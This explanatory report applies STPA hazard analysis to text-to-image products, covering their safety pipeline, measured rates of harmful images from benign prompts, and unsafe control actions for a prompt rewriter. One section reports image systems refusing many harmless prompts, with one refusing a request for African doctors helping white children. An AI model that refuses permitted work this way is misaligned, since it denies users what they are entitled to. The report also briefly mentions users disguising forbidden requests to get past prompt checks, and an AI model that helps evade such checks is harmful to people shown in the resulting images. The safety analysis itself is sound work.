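# Can System-Theoretic Process Analysis find the harmful images that harmless prompts produce?

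## Image products and the idea that safety belongs to the whole system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out, before an accident happens, how a system could cause one. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it, and its main users today work in aviation, defence and the car industry. An analyst draws a diagram of who controls what in the system and works in four steps from the losses people want to avoid to the events that could cause them. Older methods look mainly for parts that might break, while STPA also looks for accidents in which every part works as designed.

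Image generators, which are models trained to turn text into pictures, cause similar trouble. They sometimes return sexualised, demeaning or false pictures to people who neither asked for them nor hinted at wanting them, and often nobody can identify a broken part. Judging whether STPA can find those pictures in advance requires some understanding of what an image product consists of and of the theory of accidents behind the method.

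### The parts of an image product

People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Their requests pass through several components before reaching the generator, and the images pass through at least one more before reaching the user. OpenAI's system is a convenient example because the company describes much of it publicly.

Suppose a user asks for a birthday card for a grandmother. A prompt rewriter, which is a language model, may expand or alter the request before the generator receives it. In OpenAI's developer tools, the main language model automatically revises prompts to get better pictures, and developers can read the revised version in a field of the response, according to OpenAI's documentation. The generator might receive a paragraph about watercolour roses, morning light and a smiling woman of seventy, none of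 which the user asked for.

The prompt check, an automated review of the request, comes next. When OpenAI added image generation to its GPT-4o model in March 2025, the chat model could refuse to start the process, and classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories such as allowed and forbidden) could still block the prompt afterwards, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes more stages. Classifiers screen the request first. A separate model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then examines all the text and any pictures the user supplied. The same model performs the image check, inspecting the finished picture before the user sees it. The next version kept the same foundations, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

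Teams of people oversee the automated parts. They write the content policies and set the thresholds, which determine how sure a classifier must be before it blocks something. A stricter threshold stops more bad pictures but also turns away more people who asked for nothing wrong. The teams use complaints, monitoring and tests to see how well they are doing, then adjust the policies and retrain the checks.

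Most of these parts have a component specification, which states what the part must do, so each can pass or fail by itself. The image check, for instance, must block pictures that violate policy. OpenAI tested it with prompts that its staff had designed to provoke violations, and it caught 598 of the 685 violating pictures, or 87.3 percent. This is a useful measure of how well one part does its job, but it doesn't cover harmful pictures that no policy forbids, or pictures from prompts that weren't meant to cause violations.

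The generator is much harder to specify, because nobody writes down what a picture of a grandmother must contain. Developers train a neural network on a very large number of captioned pictures, adjusting its numerical weights until it captures how the words go with the images. To train a diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion from 2022, they add random noise to a picture and have the network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided by the prompt. Other generators, such as OpenAI's first DALL·E from 2021, treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of visual fragments. The network learns to predict each token from the caption and the tokens before it, and it builds a new picture one token at a time, much as a language model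 builds a sentence. OpenAI would not say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, tokens or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

With either technique, the network fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, using regularities in its training pictures. For example, it determines the skin colour, clothes and type of house given to the grandmother on the card. No line of code specifies these details, so a reviewer cannot look them up and correct them.

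### Safety as a control problem

Car ferries in Washington state once came to a standstill because rental cars would not drive off after the crossing. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as every parked car does on a ferry. Neither the ferry nor any component of the cars had failed in this case, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe in their handbook for STPA users.

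Engineers usually deal with a complicated system by taking it apart, studying the pieces and combining the results. This works for weight. According to Leveson and Thomas, it works for other properties only if the pieces operate independently, each behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, no feedback loops connect them, and an analyst can examine their interactions two at a time. The anti-theft device would have passed any test in a car park, but it became a nuisance on the boat.

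System theorists call a property emergent when it arises from the way the parts interact and cannot be found by adding up the properties of the individual parts. In Leveson's view, safety is emergent but reliability is not, since a part can be reliable by itself. Reliable parts can therefore make an unsafe system, and a part may fail often without hurting anyone if the rest of the system compensates.

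Leveson built these ideas into a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on which STPA is based. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, April 2026) gives the current version of the theory. To be safe, a system must stay within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Each constraint needs a controller to enforce it, which can be a computer program, an operator, a manager or a government inspector. The controller issues commands to the process beneath it and receives feedback about the results. It also has a process model, which represents the state of the process as beliefs in a person or stored variables in software. Accidents happen when the controls do not enforce the constraints, often because the process model no longer matches the process.

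Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Scientists had once shown this, but nobody had repeated the test after the catalyst's composition changed. The chemicals reacted, and gas built up. An automatic system then closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. The system was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. Leveson points out that the protective equipment had worked as designed until the explosion.

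Software makes accidents of this kind more common because it does not wear out. According to Leveson, it contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. The fault usually lies in the requirements, because the developers assumed something false about the system or did not provide for a state it could enter.

STAMP therefore measures risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. This makes it harder to compare designs or set limits, because the strength of a set of controls has no unit. With a probability, an engineer can rank two designs and a regulator can set a limit, as American authorities do for the expected casualties of a rocket launch. Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, acknowledge that easy comparison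 is an attraction of the older approach, though they doubt the numbers behind it.

### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander launched on 3 January 1999 to study the climate near Mars's south pole. It reached the planet on 3 December, apparently in good health. As planned, its signal stopped when it turned to enter the atmosphere and its antenna swung away from Earth. It was due to transmit again after landing, but no signal came. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board, whose findings make up JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board had to reconstruct the cause from designs and tests, but it had "little doubt" about what the cause was.

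The lander was designed to descend by parachute and then on engines. Its three legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact or the lander might tip over. The flight software read every sensor a hundred times a second and treated two touchdown readings in a row from one sensor as a landing.

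Unfolding a leg also made its sensor give a brief false signal, as engineers knew. In tests, these signals lasted from 5 to 33 milliseconds on average, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to fill two readings. The software then recorded a landing for that leg, and nothing in the code erased the record when the signal ended. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the radar triggered the last stage of the descent. The software then checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that showed a touchdown while the lander was still in the air. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed the check. With a landing on record, a sensor judged healthy and the shutdown function enabled, the software cut the engines. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour.

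The system requirements should have prevented this, because they ruled out any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the ground, later changed to 40. The same requirement called for sampling to begin before the lander entered the atmosphere, to avoid the sudden changes in processor load that had caused problems on other missions. The software specification included the early sampling but omitted the ban on early use. JPL's board thought that this omission may have led the programmers to overlook the need to reset the stored value. Engineers on the next lander fixed the fault by adding one line of code.

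Several people came close to finding the fault in time. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 gave an indication of the false signals. Two weeks later the programmers reviewed the landing code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were wrongly connected because of an error in a wiring drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads, and the sensors responded properly, but they did not unfold the legs again. The fault was discovered during a test of the next lander, when an engineer pressed a touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised that the engines still shut down.

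The sensors gave the signals normal for their type, and the engines would have obeyed the command they received. Whether the software behaved as designed is disputed. Leveson and Thomas write that its engineers chose to start it early, whereas JPL's board traced the early start to the system requirements. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) attributes the underlying cause to "inadequate software design and systems test", though the software did satisfy the specification its programmers had. It broke a requirement of the whole system that had never reached them. In STAMP terms, the controller had a false process model because it had stored a record of a landing that had not happened, and the feedback that could have corrected the record did not change it.

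### What FMEA looks for

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is an older method in which an analyst lists the ways each part or function could fail and what each failure would do to the system. Many engineers also rate the severity and probability of each failure. On one scale for spacecraft, the worst severity is the loss of the mission or of life, and a "probable" failure has more than a one percent chance of occurring. FMEA is good for finding single parts whose failure would be fatal, and a team can start it before the hardware is finished by analyzing broad functions. Rising and Leveson object that it does not capture interactions between components or the effects of several failures at once. They are promoting a rival method, but this weakness does follow from analyzing one failure at a time.

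The obvious entries in such a table for the lander's touchdown sensor are that it never signals and that it always signals. The designers had provided for both. If one sensor did not signal, the next leg to touch down would stop the engines, and when testers simulated a sensor stuck on, the software correctly ignored it. That test gave the engineers some confidence in the code. A momentary signal from a normal sensor is harder to fit into the table. An alert analyst might have included it, but would have seen the danger only by also knowing how the software stored sensor readings.

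Still, a search for failures did find this hazard before the landing. After a companion spacecraft was lost in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL experts built a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the faults that could cause it. JPL's board records that the tree included a premature touchdown signal. But the experts accepted an incorrect description of the software and its testing from Lockheed Martin, the contractor, without checking the actual code.

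An FMEA of an image product would have entries for a prompt check that passes a forbidden request and for an image check that misses a forbidden picture. Suppose instead that the rewriter adds detail to a harmless request, as it should, and the generator renders that detail faithfully, but the picture demeans the people in it in a way that no policy mentions. This harm is emergent because it comes from the combination of components, and nobody could identify it from any one component's specification. An analyst could add the entry "generator produces a demeaning picture", but that would describe only the result and leave out the rewriter's contribution and the gap in the policy.

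## Harmful images from benign prompts: what counts and what has been measured

A team that wants to find harmful images in advance has to agree on which images count. Researchers at Google published a formal definition in 2024 that is a good starting point, although it is too broad in one respect and too narrow in another.

### A definition

Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, write *t* for a prompt, *i* for the picture a generator makes from it, and *H* for a function that measures how harmful a text or a picture is. Harm amplification occurs when

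*H(i) > H(t) + τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that the makers of each product choose for themselves. In one of their examples, the prompt "Person venting frustration" led Stable Diffusion 2.1 to produce a picture spattered with blood.

*H* depends on human judgement. Hao and colleagues scored 1,125 prompts and their pictures by the share of trained raters who found each one sexually explicit or violent. Five or six people rated the prompts and pictures separately, and any rise in the share from prompt to picture counted as amplification. Sexual amplification was significantly more common in pictures of women than in pictures of men, while violent amplification showed no significant difference. The pairs came from a public contest to find generators' failures, so they can show patterns among failures but not how often ordinary users encounter them.

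The formula is too broad because it also covers a violent prompt that returns an even more violent picture, whereas a benign prompt must have an *H(t)* close to zero. The formula is also too narrow because Hao and colleagues treat stereotypes separately from safety. A person demeaned by a stereotype loses some dignity, which STPA can count as a loss, so a hazard analysis should include both stereotypes and safety harms.

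An emergent harm from a benign prompt must therefore meet three conditions. First, a picture or collection of pictures sexualises people, demeans them, shows something false or otherwise causes someone to lose something of value. Second, the prompt neither states nor hints at a wish for this. Third, nobody could have identified the harm by reading any single component's specification. An image check that lets a sexual picture through may have failed its specification, but that failure does not explain why a request for a picnic produced the picture.

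There are three places where such a harm can arise:

- **Between the parts:** each component does its job, but the combination produces a harmful picture.
- **Inside the generator:** the network fills in something harmful that the prompt left open, and no specification covers that detail.
- **In use:** each picture is acceptable by itself, and the harm comes from where people put it or from how many similar ones accumulate.

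Other problems can look much the same to an observer, but they involve someone who intends harm. Some users describe a forbidden picture in innocent-sounding words to get past a prompt check. Attackers sometimes tamper with a model so that it gives harmful pictures to other people. Someone may also misuse a correct picture, for instance by passing off an illustration of a flood as a news photograph. A company can respond to these problems by banning users or securing its models, but neither response helps when everyone involved meant well. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because a prompt check examines only the words, and people with different motives can type the same ones.

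### Unrequested sexual content in DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) describes the problem in detail and is an early account of it. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images for a prompt that began "An individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park". It did the same for a prompt that asked for "Sarah's face", with her mouth wide open and her arms folded near her chest as if shocked, and for one about two men chasing a woman. OpenAI saw the effect with both sexes, but especially with women.

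To reduce it, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise racy pictures, the company's term for nudity and sexual content. When the classifier flagged a picture, the system sent the prompt back to the generator with a signal that steered the noise-removal steps away from anything the classifier would flag. On a set of prompts designed to provoke the effect, the rate for the launch version was 0.7 percent. The card gives no rate for the early version, so outsiders cannot calculate the improvement. The rate in ordinary use was probably lower, since most people do not write prompts likely to cause trouble. But OpenAI used automatic classifiers to judge pictures in its evaluations, so the count would leave out any racy picture they missed. The best version of its racy-image classifier caught 78.1 percent of 64 difficult pictures, many of them offensive only in a small area.

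The suggestive pictures arose inside the generator. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, but it had also relaxed its broader filters on sexual and violent material. Those broader filters removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which biased the generator against drawing women. OpenAI does not connect the relaxed filters with the picnic pictures, but a filter that protects women from sexualisation can also cause the generator to leave women out of its pictures. A specification that covers only sexual content would miss this.

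The same card describes a problem with how the parts interacted. Pictures of people in the early trial tended to show young white women, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT, which rewrote the prompts, to describe more varied people. Early versions of the rewriting sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes or giving human characteristics to non-human things, even though each part was doing its job. An unwanted person in a landscape is only a nuisance, but similar additions can misrepresent history, as happened with Google's Gemini in 2024.

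The generator also occasionally drew public figures whom users hadn't named. OpenAI examined more than 100,000 requests from the trial and found public figures in about 3,500 images, though users had presumably asked for many of them. OpenAI responded with a longer blocklist of names, refusals by ChatGPT and a check on finished pictures, which is the only one of the three that can catch a public figure the prompt didn't mention.

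### White volunteers and stock photographs

In December 2025, The Guardian tested Google's new image generator, Nano Banana Pro, with the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa". *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals* reports that, in tens of attempts, all but two of the pictures showed a white woman with Black children gathered around her. Many also had huts with grass roofs behind the group. The tool also sometimes added the logos of large charities to its pictures of humanitarian aid.

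The logos do harm even in a single picture, because they falsely suggest that a charity was involved, which could damage its reputation. A single picture of a white volunteer might be accurate, since white women do volunteer in Africa, but the pictures become demeaning when, across many of them, the person who helps is nearly always white and the people who need help are Black. Both problems most likely come from the generator's training, though an outsider cannot rule out that a rewriter contributed.

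The Guardian's test used one prompt and an unspecified number of attempts. Such a lopsided result is good evidence of a pattern for that prompt, but it doesn't establish a rate for requests in general. The model tested is also no longer Google's latest. Google's *Nano Banana 2.1* page now describes the model's successor as the company's best image model.

Pictures like these can do more damage once they circulate. Down (2025), in *Aid agencies found to use AI-generated images in campaigns*, reported that AI pictures of extreme poverty, children and survivors of sexual violence were flooding stock photo sites, and that leading health charities increasingly used them. The Guardian's fuller online version, *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*, reported that dozens came up in searches for words such as "poverty". Adobe was selling licences for about £60 to one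 picture whose caption described a white volunteer giving medical advice to young Black children in an African village. Joaquín Abela, chief executive of the stock site Freepik, said responsibility lay with the people who consume such media, not with the platforms.

Some of these pictures are weak evidence about benign prompts, because their captions are explicit enough that their makers may have requested the stereotype. But they do show how harm in use can build up without anyone misusing anything. A charity's designer searches for "poverty" and picks a striking picture, the campaign raises money, and the site supplies more of what sells.

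Medicine provides a less obvious example. *Visualizing cancer and survivorship with generative AI* (2025) examined pictures from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They mostly showed white women and the imagery of breast cancer campaigns, even when the prompt named no type of cancer. Hospitals, treatment equipment and visible effects on the body were largely missing unless the prompt asked for them. The study suggests that such pictures could influence public sympathy and funding if they became standard, but it did not measure that effect, and both generators were already old. Artificial pictures of patients do already appear in publications and teaching material, according to *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (2025).

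Some cases cannot be classified without the original request. IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased' After AI Edits* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Stanford University student complained that a promotional picture for the university's dining service had altered his race and gender, and that he blamed AI editing. The change would be an emergent harm from a benign prompt if someone had asked only for better lighting, but not if they had asked for a different mix of students.

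### How often it happens

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of safe and unsafe prompts. They trained the same generator on seven collections of pictures, each with between 0 and 9.6 percent unsafe pictures, and gave each resulting model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 unsafe ones. They then used a classifier to detect violence, nudity, hate and other forbidden content in the resulting images.

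*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on up to 1,800 harmless prompts that look risky, such as a request for a tutorial on blowing up infrastructure in the video game *Minecraft*. Three AI models then voted on whether each picture was harmful.

The third study starts from harmful requests. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) used a language model to turn captions from news photographs into unsafe prompts. They gave the prompts to five open models, which anyone can download, and asked people to rate 1,500 of the resulting images.

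| Study | Prompts | Share of harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues | Safe | 0.5–1.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Harmless but risky-looking | 5.4–10.8% |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Unsafe | 18.3–29.2% |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Captions made unsafe | 34.5% (self-harm) to 89.2% (gore) |

The studies define harm differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The large gap between safe and unsafe prompts is real, because it also appears within a single experiment. But the unsafe rows mostly measure how well a generator follows a harmful instruction. If a model draws gore on request, the harm is not emergent, because the prompt asked for it. The original news captions would have made a useful test of benign prompts, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues used them mainly to compare the quality of harmful and harmless pictures.

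For safe prompts, the classifier flagged 5 to 15 pictures per thousand as unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier errors. The number did not rise with the share of unsafe pictures in the training data. Their experiment therefore puts a rough ceiling on the rate for prompts like theirs, but it cannot distinguish a rate of zero from one in a thousand. That difference matters a great deal for a popular product. People make 4 billion images each week with OpenAI's tools, so if even one in 100,000 were harmful, there would be 40,000 harmful images a week.

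An average can also hide a few prompts that consistently produce harmful images. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) tests a safety method on 50 short prompts that each combine the name of a country with the word "body". The paper describes these innocently worded prompts as known to reliably produce nude or otherwise unsuitable images. A random sample of 1,000 safe prompts might include none like these, so some researchers now search automatically for benign prompts that produce harmful images.

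The higher rates in *OVERT* should also be read with care. Cheng and colleagues kept prompts that another model often refused, so their collection is much closer to the borderline than everyday requests. They also counted copyright violations as harm, which raised the average. On four of the five systems, 16.5 to 24.5 percent of the pictures in that category counted as harmful. For harmless prompts that touched on sexual subjects, the rate ranged from zero to 6 percent.

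Classifiers are poor at recognising some of the harms that matter most here. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that automatic moderation tools missed much of the harmful material and could not effectively flag stereotypes or the promotion of hate. A study that relies on such tools will count nudity far better than demeaning pictures, so a low total may partly reflect harmful images that the tools missed.

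Harmful requests can also produce harms that nobody requested. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) gave openly unsafe prompts to ten versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompts did not mention race, but Black people made up about 12 percent of the people in all the pictures and 25 percent of those in the violent ones. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, written for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims. It illustrated them all, and for three it added convincing details that nobody had requested, such as a real news presenter. These cases fall outside the definition because the prompts were not benign, but the additions resemble the white volunteer and the charity logos and probably come from the same tendency to fill gaps with whatever seems typical.

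Much of this research also tests the generator without the rest of the product. Friedrich and colleagues tested generators by themselves, Giakoumoglou and colleagues switched off external filters, and Cheng and colleagues told DALL·E 3 to use their prompts unchanged. These methods are sensible for isolating a generator, but they remove the rewriters and checks whose interactions STPA is meant to analyse. Evidence of harms that arise from those interactions therefore comes mainly from incidents and companies' own accounts.

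### Two hard cases

Suppose a hundred people each ask for a picture of a person, and all receive a white face. No single picture is harmful, so the formula gives zero for each, but together they imply that people are white unless someone specifies otherwise.

For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave two commercial generators four prompts, "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic" added, and collected 3,200 pictures. Software classed 96.4 percent of the faces as white. Of the 1,600 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it classed none as Black or Asian, and 93.7 percent as women. It classed 70.6 percent of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men, but the share depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. "A human being" gave 99.2 percent men, while "someone" gave 72.5 percent women. Software that infers race and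 gender from a face makes mistakes, but hardly enough to create differences this large.

Such a pattern should count as an emergent harm, because no user asked for it and a check that inspects one picture at a time cannot detect it. The formula can cover it if *H* applies to a set of pictures as well as to each one. People may also need the pictures combined to see the pattern. *GLEaN* (2026) blends more than 1,000 pictures from the same prompt into a single face to show the public what a generator tends to draw.

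Choosing a standard is difficult because the faces could reflect the world's population, the user's country or an even mixture. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its choice might not match any particular culture. People who disagree about the right proportions can still agree that a set of 1,600 faces with no Black or Asian people is wrong. For less extreme patterns, the developers have to choose and defend a standard before anyone can say whether the product has met it.

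Refusing harmless prompts is the opposite problem. The five systems that Cheng and colleagues tested refused between 2.0 and 51.7 percent of them. Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Rewriting the prompts reduced refusals but often changed what the user had asked for. For prompts related to illegal activities, only 44 percent of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

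A refusal can hurt people, especially when it follows a pattern, but it is not a harmful image, and counting it as one would make the definition less clear. Sadki (2026) reports that one system refused to show Black African doctors helping poor and sick white children, a harmless request that reverses the usual stereotype. A product that refused every request would also score perfectly on every measure of harmful images. In a hazard analysis, the team can list the inability to get a legitimate image as a separate loss, so that the analysis includes the drawbacks of a stricter check as well as its benefits.

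## How STPA derives unsafe control actions, worked on an image product

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides STPA into four steps: defining the losses and hazards, modeling the control structure, identifying unsafe control actions, and working out the loss scenarios that could cause them. These steps do not depend on physical machinery. The handbook's running example is an aircraft, but Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, applied the steps to an online service whose engineers must decide when to go back to an earlier version of the software. They report that one analysis at Google took 26 engineer-hours and found seven critical flaws in a design that was ready to ship, but they do not compare it with another kind of review of the same design.

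The image product in this example was invented for this report. A user's request goes first to a prompt check. A prompt rewriter then expands the request and sends the result to the generator, and an image check inspects the picture. The analysis follows a single control action, the prompt rewriter sending an expanded prompt to the generator.

### Losses and hazards

In the handbook's definition, a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders". Analysts list the people with a stake in the system, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. An image product's stakeholders include its users, the company, the people who see the pictures and the people or groups the pictures show. Three losses are enough for the example:

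- **L-1:** People in a picture, or the groups they belong to, lose dignity.
- **L-2:** People who see a picture lose an accurate understanding of its subject.
- **L-3:** A user loses the chance to get a legitimate picture.

A hazard is "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference with a nuclear power plant. If the plant releases radioactive material, the wind and the distance to the nearest city help to determine whether anyone dies. Engineers cannot control the wind, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. Similarly, a user might delete a demeaning picture at once, or a charity might print it on thousands of leaflets. The company has little control over that, but it does control what the product delivers:

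- **H-1:** The product delivers a picture that sexualises or demeans people when the user requested nothing of the kind. [L-1]
- **H-2:** The product delivers a picture that contradicts something the request settled. [L-2, L-3]
- **H-3:** The product delivers no picture in response to a harmless request. [L-3]

The brackets show which losses each hazard can cause. A hazard must also be a state that nobody ever wants, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though every mid-air collision requires it. "The product draws a person" is not a hazard for the same reason. "The rewriter adds an unwanted detail" is not a hazard because it names a component and describes only one possible cause of a hazard. A team that started from it could easily overlook other causes.

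Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts not to use "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazards are supposed to define that term. "Demeans" in H-1 is somewhat vague in the same way. A team would have to define it with a test, such as the share of trained raters who find a picture demeaning.

The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a system-level constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the product must not deliver such pictures. A second kind of constraint applies when prevention fails, and requires the company to detect any such picture the product delivers and limit the damage. Neither constraint mentions a classifier or any other solution, because choosing one this early could rule out better designs.

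### The control structure

The handbook describes a control structure as "a system model that is composed of feedback control loops". The diagram contains controllers, the processes they control, control actions, feedback, and any other information passed between the parts. Commands point down the page and feedback points up, so a component's height shows its authority.

The safety team is at the top of the diagram for the image product. It gives the prompt check a policy and the rewriter instructions, and it receives complaints and logs. The prompt check and the rewriter are side by side below it. The prompt check permits or blocks requests, and the rewriter sends expanded prompts down to the generator. The image check can withhold the finished picture.

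The rewriter counts as a controller even though it only passes on text. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence by purposeful decision-making in pursuit of a goal, usually with some authority over the component below. The rewriter selects words to get a particular kind of picture, and the generator works from those words. The generator may still not draw everything in the prompt. An arrow in the diagram means only that a command can be sent, and later steps examine what happens when the command has no effect.

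Analysts can work out what information a controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller that must respond to a skid has to know that the aircraft is skidding, so it needs a signal such as wheel speed. The same reasoning gives three rows for the rewriter:

| Responsibility | What the rewriter must know | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| Add detail to vague requests | Which details the request leaves open | The request |
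| Keep the details the user has settled | Which details are settled, including in earlier pictures | The whole conversation |
| Send only text that the prompt check has approved | Whether the check has approved this exact text | A verdict tied to that text |

In the example, the developers wrote the first two responsibilities into the rewriter's component specification. They left out the third because screening was assigned to the prompt check. A careful reviewer might notice the gap from the diagram alone, and if nobody does, the next step gives another chance to find it.

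### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that, "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". The context is essential, because engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were dangerous in every context. *An STPA Primer* by Leveson, Thomas and colleagues (2013) gives the example of opening a train's doors, which is dangerous while the train is moving but necessary when it has stopped at a platform.

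A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller withholds it, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives it, and this leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete, but an analyst still has to think of the contexts. They also give each unsafe control action five parts: a source, a type, a control action, a context and a link to a hazard. In their example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, the source is the brake controller, the type is "provides", the control action is the brake command, and the context is a normal takeoff. The linked hazard is that the aircraft slows down after the point in the takeoff when it no longer should.

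Withholding a control action is easy to overlook because the controller does nothing. Suppose a user asks for an image of a volunteer helping children in Africa, and the rewriter passes the request on unchanged. The generator fills in the details the user left out from its training and draws a white woman surrounded by Black children, as Google's tool did when The Guardian tested it. The unsafe control action is that the rewriter does not send an expanded prompt when the request is vague and the generator's defaults would produce a stereotype.

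This entry has no suitable hazard to link to. H-1 concerns a single picture, and one picture of a white volunteer may demean nobody. Thomas and colleagues encountered a similar gap when they considered an engineer who goes back to an earlier version although the current one is causing users no trouble. None of their four hazards fitted, so they proposed a fifth, that the service cannot keep to its release schedule. The list for the image product also needs an addition:

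- **H-4:** The product's pictures for similar requests, taken together, tie a group of people to a demeaning role. [L-1]

With that hazard in place, the table has an entry for each type:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | **UCA-1:** The prompt rewriter does not send an expanded prompt to the generator when the request is vague and the generator's defaults would supply a stereotype. | H-4 |
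| Given | **UCA-2:** The prompt rewriter sends an expanded prompt with added attributes to the generator when the request already fixes those attributes. | H-2 |
| Wrong time or order | **UCA-3:** The prompt rewriter sends an expanded prompt to the generator after the prompt check has approved only the original request. | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | **UCA-4:** The prompt rewriter continues to send an attribute added for one picture after the user has moved on to edits where it does not belong. | H-1, H-2 |

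UCA-2 would occur if a user requested a portrait of four sisters from a Korean family and the rewriter, whose instructions call for variety in groups of people, gave each sister a different ethnicity. The picture would then misrepresent the family. This breaks the rewriter's specification, which requires it to keep what the user has settled, and an ordinary test of the rewriter could reveal the fault. The same cell could hold more entries, because analysts following the handbook also consider whether a command with adjustable content could have too much of it, too little, or the wrong kind.

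UCA-4 requires a conversation with several pictures. A user asks for a family eating dinner during a power cut, and the rewriter adds worn clothes and a bare room for atmosphere. The user then asks for the same family at a school prize-giving. If "worn clothes" stays in the prompt, the family looks poor at the prize-giving, although nobody mentioned poverty. OpenAI's developer tools let users refine a picture over several turns by referring to earlier ones. Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* warns that earlier pictures in a chat may affect later ones even when the user changes the prompt. The worn clothes could therefore carry over from the earlier picture even if the rewriter dropped the words.

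Strictly, the fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time, such as continuous braking. An analyst could instead treat each expanded prompt as an instantaneous command and record the worn clothes under "given". The problem stays on the list either way.

UCA-3 is the least obvious of the four, because the rewriter's description may be perfectly good. In the five-part form, the source is the prompt rewriter, the type is wrong order, and the control action is sending an expanded prompt to the generator. The context is that the check has approved only the original request, and the link is to H-1. It would be wrong to write "The rewriter sends an expanded prompt that results in a demeaning picture", because this gives the outcome and omits the context, so nobody could tell when the rewriter should not have sent the prompt. It would also be wrong to write "The rewriter sends an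 expanded prompt when it wrongly believes the check has approved it", because this gives a cause instead of the context. Causes belong in the fourth step, where the same action may have several.

UCA-3 belongs on the list even if the image check is expected to catch any bad picture. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to include such actions because a safeguard may not work in the worst case. That is sensible for image products. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to provoke violations, 1.09 percent of the prompts led its main model to produce a forbidden picture that no safeguard blocked.

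To find contexts more systematically, *An STPA Primer* recommends listing the conditions that matter and examining every combination. For the rewriter, the two most important conditions are whether the request leaves people's appearance open and whether the check has approved the expanded text. Of the four combinations, adding attributes is acceptable only when the appearance is open and the text has been approved.

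When the appearance is open and the text is unapproved, both of the rewriter's options can be unsafe. Sending the expanded prompt is UCA-3, but falling back on the original request may be UCA-1. The train has a comparable problem if there is a fire on board while it is moving, since opening the doors could injure passengers and keeping them closed could trap them. The *Primer* looks for a solution outside the door controller, such as letting passengers escape into another carriage while the brakes stop the train. The rewriter's problem can also be solved outside the rewriter, by having the prompt check read the expanded text before the generator receives it.

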